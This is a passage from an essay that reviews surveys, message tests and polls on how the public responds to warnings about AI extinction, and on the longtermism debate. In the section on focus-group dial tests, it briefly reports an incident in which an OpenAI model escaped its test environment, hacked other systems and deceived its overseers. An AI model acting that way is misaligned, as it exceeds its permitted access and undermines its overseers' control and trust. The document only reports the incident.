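They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and gave two of its versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
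| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra result suggests that sympathy for the victims makes people focus on the deaths. More people notice that a species would disappear when the victims are animals they feel less sympathy for. Sterilisation had a similar effect in Britain, but in the United States the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

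The reminder matters most for advocates. A few sentences about the future doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit, so his view is less alien to the public than the first answer suggests. But the reminder also directed participants' attention and came close to explaining why extinction was different, and half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed. The utopian version also guaranteed a wonderful future, which advocates can't honestly do.

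These percentages also leave out everyone who didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order. In the British group that saw the original version, 44 of the 257 participants did not rank them that way. With them included, the reminder raised agreement from 19% to 39%.

By contrast, of the 28 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause and gave the expected ranking, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. A person who already thinks this way may easily overestimate how quickly a listener will come to the same view. The present-lives argument avoids this problem because it starts from the deaths most people already have in mind.

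### Where the public ranks it

People can also believe that extinction would be terrible without putting its prevention first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63% of whom agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this and believed it already spent 2%. Ord estimated that the real figure was less than 0.001%.

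People were less enthusiastic when they had to choose between issues. In 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, ahead of transport and car crashes but behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

People disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation of its rank, a measure of how widely the answers varied, was 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top or near the bottom. An advocate is probably dealing with two quite different audiences, not with a public that finds extinction moderately important.

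A low estimate of the danger doesn't explain the low ranking. The median American in 2022 put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, and the median respondent in a Chinese sample of 143 put it at 15%. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the medians were 30% and 40%, respectively. This is a problem for Nanda's plan to start from a 1% chance of extinction from AI, because many people could accept that number and still think hospitals are a higher priority.

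Researchers tried to change this in two experiments. The first had 1,000 American participants. Half began by considering a disaster that would kill a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The researchers hoped this would make the stakes of extinction clearer, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants divided resources between extinction and five ordinary issues, such as healthcare and education, their priorities hardly changed.

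In the second study, 568 Americans either took a fifteen-minute course in expected value or went straight to the questions. The course used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for, and most of those who took it could do the exercises. The course changed neither their threshold nor their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Longtermists rely on this kind of reasoning to explain why small probabilities matter, so the result is discouraging for them, although the course gave people little time to change how they think.

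Comparing the two experiments is more suggestive than either result alone. Both measured priorities on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritising the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly prioritising extinction). Participants who skipped the city question in the first experiment averaged +0.54, while those who skipped the course in the second averaged −0.68. Both groups came from the same recruitment site, two months apart. One difference is that the first group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world, and they read again in the question about priorities that extinction meant everyone being killed. The second group read only about "human extinction" and its possible causes.

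The 1.2-point gap is far larger than any effect the two experiments produced, and Alexander would have predicted it. But nobody randomly assigned people to the two wordings, and the order of the questions also differed. The gap is a good reason to run an experiment, but it doesn't show that the wording caused the difference.

Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously examine how much people favour those who exist now, a preference that might explain why present problems ranked so high. Their respondents' reasons for thinking extinction bad don't fully match either the longtermist or the near-term argument. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first resembles Ord's appeal to what earlier generations built.

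People may also have a separate wish for humanity to continue. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, found that people preferred a small population that lasted a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived humanity. Someone who only added up happy lives would have no reason to care how those lives were spread over time. The preference resembles Kulveit's objection to Bostrom, that living people want the world not to end.

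### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have given some people the future-value argument and others the present-lives argument for the same AI safety cause. The closest is an undated Rethink Priorities pilot, *Longtermism summary*, signed DM. On average, respondents were close to neutral about a passage arguing that the distant future matters more than anything else because far more people will probably live then, but they supported one arguing that it would be heartless to neglect people suffering today for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

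This comparison isn't the one advocates need, because the passage about the future stated strong longtermism, which MacAskill had chosen not to promote, and the passage about the present concerned pain and injustice now, not a catastrophe that might kill everyone alive. Elsewhere in the pilot, respondents chose between spending on people today, through schools and hospitals, and spending to reduce threats that may destroy humanity. DM counted the second choice as the longtermist one. Under the present-lives argument, that choice need not be longtermist, since such threats would also kill people alive today.

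A proper test would give every participant the same AI safety proposal, the same account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the same estimate of its probability. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four endings. One group would read that the catastrophe could kill them and everyone they know, and another that it would prevent all later generations from existing. A third would read both reasons and a fourth neither. The passages should be equally long and vivid, because otherwise the test might only show that people prefer concrete writing.

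The researchers should also vary the probability, perhaps between 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If the future-value argument makes small risks seem worth preventing, as a commenter told Alexander in 2022, it should have its greatest advantage at 0.1%. The present-lives argument might do better at 10%.

The experiment could let people donate part of their payment or sign up for a course, instead of asking how much they like the proposal. This would take a large sample. If 10% of one group signed up and 12% of another, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than five times as many as in Rethink Priorities' 2024 groups. They would need to study students who might work on AI as well as the general public, since Nanda and MacAskill were mostly arguing about recruits.

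A follow-up study some months later could test MacAskill's predictions about what recruits do next. Participants could read that the danger had receded, or that faster AI progress might cure the diseases of ageing, and then say whether they still wanted to help.

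## How people respond to warnings that AI could cause extinction

The present-lives argument avoids the unpopular word "longtermism", but hearing that eight billion lives are at stake won't persuade someone who finds it absurd that AI might kill them. In 2022 advocates had good reason to fear this reaction, since MacAskill had seen people dismiss talk of AI risk as a doomsday cult. Polls and message tests since then suggest that most Americans now take the danger seriously, though few treat it as urgent.

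### "Safe" or "extinct"

The first of the 2024 studies by Rethink Priorities compared a mild description of AI work with an alarming one. About 1,400 American adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each. Every cause had a moderate and a more controversial description, and the researchers chose at random which one each person saw, so about 700 people rated each version. The moderate description of AI work was about using research and regulation to ensure that advanced AI is safe. The controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

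People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but how much less depended on the cause. The gap was large for factory farming and for digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems might be conscious. For climate change and pandemics, the two versions were about equally popular. Rethink Priorities didn't list AI in either group, which suggests that the extinction wording reduced support for AI work somewhat, but not drastically.

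The controversial pandemic description warned that man-made diseases could destroy humanity, and people liked it as much as the moderate one, so mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggested that COVID-19 had made such warnings about disease seem less alarmist. As of 2024, there had been no comparable AI disaster.

Of the two AI descriptions, only the moderate one mentioned research and regulation, so some people may have disliked the lack of a plan rather than the warning. Rethink Priorities thought larger studies could show whether people object to the word "extinction" itself or to something else, such as a cause that sounds too radical.

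### Extinction against jobs and children

Warnings about extinction did much worse when they were tested against other warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and want to build public demand for AI regulation.

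An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

Of the six themes, messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and people more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

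This result counts against opening with extinction, but a forced choice measures only how the messages rank against each other. Someone who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. The scores don't show how many people would sign a petition after reading any given message, or how many more would sign after reading about jobs than about extinction.

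Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what an advocate might say. The average for mental health was low mostly because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Weak examples might also have lowered the average for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as a "diffuse or long-term" threat, whereas Alexander's warning was about the listener's own death.

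Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist warnings about extinction. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and they find it hard to engage with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. The first reason fits their own evidence badly. Their chart of Google searches shows a huge rise in searches for "AI suicide" after news reports about teenagers who had killed themselves, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People wanted to read those reports even though they were about death. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, and explain that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. The film's influence and Rethink Priorities' result on pandemics both support the third reason,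 because they show that people can face the thought of mass death if they have seen something like it.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with concern about jobs and children, then direct it towards rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and testing before release. They admit that this "spillover" isn't guaranteed, and their focus groups give another reason to doubt it. Participants who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw the threat as political and thought it was up to them to retrain.

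The strategy also has the weakness that MacAskill saw in campaigns that promote a means instead of a goal. Someone who joins to protect jobs may be satisfied with retraining schemes or limits on automation, which would do little to stop an AI takeover. An advocate who cares mainly about extinction but talks mainly about jobs is also open to Lifland's complaint about honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar complaint, though its writer deeply disagrees with people who fear extinction. The writer respects those who fear it sincerely, but objects to organisations that survey the public for whatever message will turn people against AI.

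Political parties have also run or commissioned message tests, and the results are even harder to apply to AI safety. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey report by Blue Rose Research because its final slide shows that its purpose was to find which statements about AI increase "support for Democrats". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has its own position in that argument, but the criticism is sound. A message can win votes for a party without making anyone more worried about AI or more willing to reduce the risk.

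### Arguments and incidents

People can raise their estimates of the danger from AI after hearing the case that it could cause extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then interviewed him for 35 minutes, in which he asked him to explain his views and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

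Before and after the event, people gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they already knew about the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Average change, in percentage points |
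|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

Among newcomers, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The drop among experts came from only two people. Agreement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

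This offers advocates only some encouragement, because Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and there was no comparison group. People who had just heard his talk may have felt obliged to report a higher number. They had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already about 50% before the event began. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, although respondents weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. The event therefore shows that an hour of argument can change the estimates of interested people who are new to the subject, which makes it more relevant to recruitment than to campaigning.

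In a pilot by the advocate Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks from AI. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard survey because participants judged for themselves whether their concern had changed, and people who have just seen alarming material can easily guess the expected answer.

News of real incidents may work better than argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious found that a case for safety rules worked with all four groups if it moved from current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, to a real incident and then to future catastrophes. In the incident,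 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Future catastrophes had seemed like conjecture to participants until they heard about it.

Focus groups are too small to give an effect size, and these had no randomly assigned comparison groups that heard about the future without the incident. But the result fits the idea that the main thing warnings about extinction lack is a precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months earlier, before advocates could use this incident, so warnings about extinction might do better if someone repeated the test now.

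### How concerned Americans are

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% "not so concerned" and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Our World in Data), takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI poses a risk to humanity's survival. That seems right, provided "a risk" can be a small one. A person who put the chance at 1%, as Nanda asked people to do, could sensibly say they were somewhat concerned.

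Many people also want AI development to slow down. As Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both parties said "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

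People may want AI to slow down for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as jobs, energy use or children's safety, and they may still be optimistic about AI. In a March survey of 6,594 people, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but respondents overall were slightly more likely to be optimistic about its future than pessimistic (44% to 41%).

Public concern about AI is high, but its rise has been less dramatic. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 52% again in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned kept falling, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes had improved for two years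 before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

None of these trend questions is about human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls since 2023. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but the questions and countries differ, so the gap may not mean that concern has risen.

### Concern without priority

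Small changes in a survey question can affect whether most people or only a few appear to worry about extinction from AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports a survey that asked whether any technology would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June.

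| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| Name AI as one of their top two issues | 6% | Jain |

YouGov's question about "a technology" covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so if wording made no difference, its figure should be at least as high as Quinnipiac's. It is 32 points lower, probably in large part because "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". The method may also matter, since Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers while YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its panel. Roser excludes such opt-in polls from his comparison because they can be badly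 biased. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

In The Argument's poll, a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought it likely. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't think extinction was likely. The figures are rounded, so these fractions are rough, but most of the voters who care most about AI as a political issue seem to have some reason other than extinction.

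Part of the explanation is that people can be concerned about many things at once. In YouGov's survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Blue Rose Research prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, instead made people choose between issues. AI came 30th of 40, although it was gaining importance faster than any other issue.

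Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that AI also isn't front of mind for the public, and that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions. According to a post on the EA Forum, when the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Some of the worry recorded by direct questions about AI and survival therefore comes from being asked.

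This doesn't fully explain the responses of voters who called extinction likely. They presumably put its probability above 30%, the level at which the median American told Coleman and colleagues that preventing it should come first. Perhaps many of them imagined it happening centuries from now. If so, they could still learn from the present-lives argument that it could happen to them. If they instead believe that nobody can prevent it, they need to hear about a workable plan, and a more frightening description might make matters worse. No published study has distinguished between these explanations.

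A voter who was terrified of AI might also have had no obvious way to vote on it, because people vote for candidates and not for issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

Donors have to give up money and believe that their own gift would help, but people can support a rule in a survey without doing either. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, 86% said yes. With that much support, a politician could back such standards without fearing a public backlash. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters aren't paying much attention to an issue, officials and organised interests usually decide what happens. None of the message tests above recorded whether anyone voted, donated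 or contacted a representative.

### Whether it still sounds like science fiction

Even in the first years after ChatGPT, outright disbelief was less common than advocates feared. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, as did 70% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation. Among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

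Rethink Priorities then asked people who disagreed with the statement why. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common answer, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. If disagreement was about as common as in the first survey, where at most 41% disagreed, fewer than one in ten Americans rejected that idea.

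By 2026, even news agencies no longer treated the subject as far-fetched. In the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. Advocates who avoid the subject because they expect ordinary people to laugh are relying on an impression from before ChatGPT. People today are more likely to agree, then go back to worrying about something else.

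The worry about cultism is harder to test, because these polls measure what people think of the danger, not of the people who warn about it. A person can believe that AI threatens humanity and still find a particular group of campaigners strange. Many people do distrust some of those who warn. Leaders of AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in such leaders.

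Which danger a warning describes also matters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. The present-lives argument covers that danger too, but a warning that starts with an AI taking over by itself starts with the danger that fewer people find most worrying.

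## How the public case was made and criticised

Longtermism already had a prominent public critic when Nanda and Alexander advised advocates to leave it out of their opening. In July 2021, Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea, attacked it in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. Torres published a more comprehensive essay in Aeon later that year. *Against longtermism* called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

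### Neglect and sacrifice

Torres began the first essay by quoting Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, as saying that climate change wouldn't be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Torres asked how anyone could say this about a process that might displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050, and attributed the view to longtermism. If nearly all value lies in the far future, a disaster from which humanity can recover matters very little by comparison. Bostrom had written that even the worst catastrophes in history, such as the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000 and the risk from AI at one in ten.

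Torres illustrated where this reasoning leads by comparing lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty with helping 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster. That percentage comes to ten billion people, so by this reasoning a longtermist should choose to help them. Torres then imagined Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One would save a million living people, and the other would very slightly raise the chance that 10¹⁴ future people come to exist. By Greaves and MacAskill's own figures, the results could be equally valuable, and Torres thought they would have to toss a coin.

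Torres concluded that longtermism gives rich people a "moral excuse" for ignoring poverty and climate change. Torres also feared that political leaders who believed in longtermism could use it to justify atrocities, and cited Häggström's warning about what might happen if such leaders took Bostrom's argument to heart.

The charge of neglect follows fairly directly from strong longtermism, because money spent on AI can't also buy bed nets. The charge about atrocities needs another premise, because both of Torres's buttons save people, and someone who thinks their results are equally good can still think it wrong to kill a million people to bring about the second. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that Torres often misrepresents longtermist positions and misses how much longtermists disagree with one another. Torres acknowledged that some longtermists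 had proposed limits on what people may do for the far future, but added that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

In a later Truthdig essay, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres said that nobody in the movement had been calling for violence or for sacrificing living people in 2021, but worried that the ideology contained everything a true believer would need to justify such things. This narrower claim is easier to defend. Longtermists who accept limits on sacrifice have to get them from some other part of morality, because the arithmetic doesn't provide any. Shulman and Thornley had the same problem in mind when they described longtermism as overshooting.

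The charge of neglect was weaker as a description of how longtermists spent their money. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest longtermist funder when Torres wrote, and it spent about four-fifths of its budget on non-longtermist work. A critic could answer that Open Philanthropy was not following its own theory, and that the theory would still be dangerous if someone with more power followed it consistently.

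The philosopher Alice Crary traced longtermism's problems to the method it inherited from effective altruism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy in 2023, she argued that effective altruists assess one intervention at a time, by its measurable effect on well-being, and so can't see the unjust institutions that keep producing misery. In her view, longtermists attracted so much money because their programme leaves the existing economic system alone.

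Crary also disagreed with Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism and who shares some of her doubts about longtermism. Singer wrote that if this is a decisive moment in history, enabling people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to help as anything else, and if it isn't, doing so will still have been worthwhile. Crary replied that poverty relief chosen by the same method has the same blind spot.

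Both Torres and Crary cited a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation as evidence of where longtermism leads. Beckstead suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He was describing effects on the long-run future, and noted that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives matter about equally. The passage is one of the clearest examples of the future-value argument changing how much it matters to save a living person.

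Little of this criticism applies to the present-lives argument. Someone who counts only living people has no reason to treat a billion deaths as minor, and may well rank climate change higher than a longtermist would. In the essay, Torres quotes Tallinn's guess that superintelligence will present an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years", but doesn't consider that it would then threaten the essay's readers.

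Torres would probably have distrusted a change of message, though. The essay quotes an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who worried that the movement might alienate potential members by underrating climate change. Torres thought it wouldn't mean much if longtermists began to "care" about the climate for reasons like this.

### The reception of *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill's book came out in August 2022 and reached a far larger public than either essay. It was a New York Times bestseller, and MacAskill appeared on a late-night television show and many podcasts. In *Book Review*, his post on the book, Alexander joked that if the point of publishing a book is to have a publicity campaign, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare.

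In his reply to Alexander that month, MacAskill had described the coverage as mostly positive and said that critics objected less to longtermism than to utilitarianism and the movement's rich friends. Other writers' accounts support the first claim. The philosopher Michael Plant, who disagreed with the book, wrote that the reviews and profiles were "usually glowing" (Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). The journalist Kelsey Piper, who shares most of MacAskill's outlook, also found the public reception broadly positive (Piper, in *What We Owe The Future*). Even Crary called the media attention "largely positive", at least until FTX collapsed that November.

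The second half is less well supported. According to a City Journal survey of the reviews, some critics did criticise the book's admirers. Christine Emba wrote in the Washington Post that its perspective let "tech, finance and philosophy elites" indulge their anti-humanistic tendencies, and Kathleen Stock mocked its appeal to tech entrepreneurs who dream of freezing their own heads. But several reviewers rejected the idea itself. Regina Rini called this kind of moral philosophy "actuarial science fiction" and the book "more clever than wise". Kieran Setiya argued in the Boston Review that we should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but needn't have thought beforehand that creating them would improve the world. If he is right, the future-value argument loses most of its strength as a reason to prevent extinction.

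MacAskill wrote that he was relying mainly on trade reviews, interviews and profiles. These are good evidence of whether journalists liked the book, but not of whether philosophers accepted its premises.

Plant made the most detailed case against those premises. MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be lots of them, and that we can make their lives go better, and he presents these claims as simple and not particularly controversial. Plant pointed out that the same form of argument would support "philosopherism". Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but it doesn't follow that they are a key moral priority. He also thought the term "future people" hides the fact that most people in the far future are hypothetical, because our choices affect whether they ever exist, whereas a stranger on the other side of the world exists whatever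 we do. MacAskill discusses this only in chapter 8, and Plant thought it wrong to tell general readers that the premise was uncontroversial when philosophers "disagree furiously" about it.

This complaint resembles Lifland's objection to advocates who claim that concern for the near term is enough, because both are about telling newcomers that a disputed step is easy. Another reviewer, in Democracy's *The Long Long Long Run*, asked whether philosophers should be salespeople. So an advocate who opens with longtermism isn't necessarily more candid than one who opens with the danger.

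Plant also doubted that longtermism changes what anyone should do. He wrote that people already have reasons to care about AI, pandemics and war, and that GPT-4's release after the book's publication had made advanced AI "a very present concern". Nanda made a similar point when arguing for work on AI, whereas Plant was arguing against longtermism.

The book would in any case have been an odd test of introducing AI safety through longtermism, since MacAskill told Alexander that AI takeover was only a small part of it. Piper pointed to a footnote in which he put the chance of losing control of the future to AI this century at around 3%, well below what most longtermists believed. He was more worried that people would succeed in setting an AI's goals but choose bad ones, so he wrote at length about improving society's values. Piper thought that most people in the field were trying to stop a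 particular technology from killing everyone within a hundred years, often out of concern for the trillions who might live later. But she also wrote that "most longtermists are scared", and she found that fear missing from the book.

### The wording of later appeals

The next attempts to reach the public came after ChatGPT's release and left out longtermism. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A month later the Future of Life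 Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for superintelligence to be prohibited.

| Appeal | What it asks for | What is at stake | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Truth, jobs, "our civilization", and humans' place in it | Not mentioned |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Extinction | Not mentioned |
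| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | That nobody build superintelligence | Everyone's life | Not in the title |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Work, freedom, dignity, control, national security and possibly extinction | Not mentioned |

The pause letter never uses the word "extinction". It asks whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It comes closest to longtermism in its promise of "a flourishing future with AI", but the reward it describes is a long "AI summer" in which society has time to adapt. The letter had over 27,000 signatures by early May. Signatories included Tallinn, Soares and Critch, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher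 Gary Marcus. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely.

The 22-word extinction statement doesn't explain why extinction would be bad. A longtermist can sign it for the sake of future generations, and someone with a person-affecting view can sign it for the sake of the eight billion people who would die. Both can also accept its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which threaten many living people and might also end humanity. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement is meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks.

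Of the four, only the book's title states the present-lives argument plainly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), a commentary on the October 2025 appeal, takes "dies" to mean that probably everyone on the planet literally dies. It also lists the risk of "losing control over the future", which would matter to a longtermist even if nobody died.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* has the broadest coalition. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement lists extinction last among its concerns, after the loss of jobs and civil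 liberties, and introduces it with the word "even". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining why he signed, spoke of AI that would "groom our kids".

The 2025 statement's demand for "strong public buy-in" was also new. The pause letter had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it would have allowed powerful systems once their makers could show that the benefits were likely and the risks manageable. The 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until the public agreed as well. This requirement is close to the consent Häggström wanted, and it gives living people a veto without any claim about how long humanity might last.

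An appeal that needs signatures from bishops, economists and actors has to leave out whatever some of them would reject, and a disputed theory of population ethics is an obvious candidate. This is a simpler explanation for the missing references to future generations than that Nanda and Alexander won the argument. Most of the wording is also vague enough to suit people concerned about AI risk for either longtermist or near-term reasons.

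### From sacrifice to distraction

Once advocates warned that AI might kill everyone within decades, critics could no longer object simply that these advocates valued unborn people above living ones. Many instead said that the danger was speculative and that talking about it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Some of the first people to respond to the pause letter were researchers it had cited. Its first footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, Gebru and her co-authors published a reply. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and overlooked harms that companies were already causing by deploying AI, such as the exploitation of workers. They traced this focus to longtermism, although the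 letter doesn't mention it.

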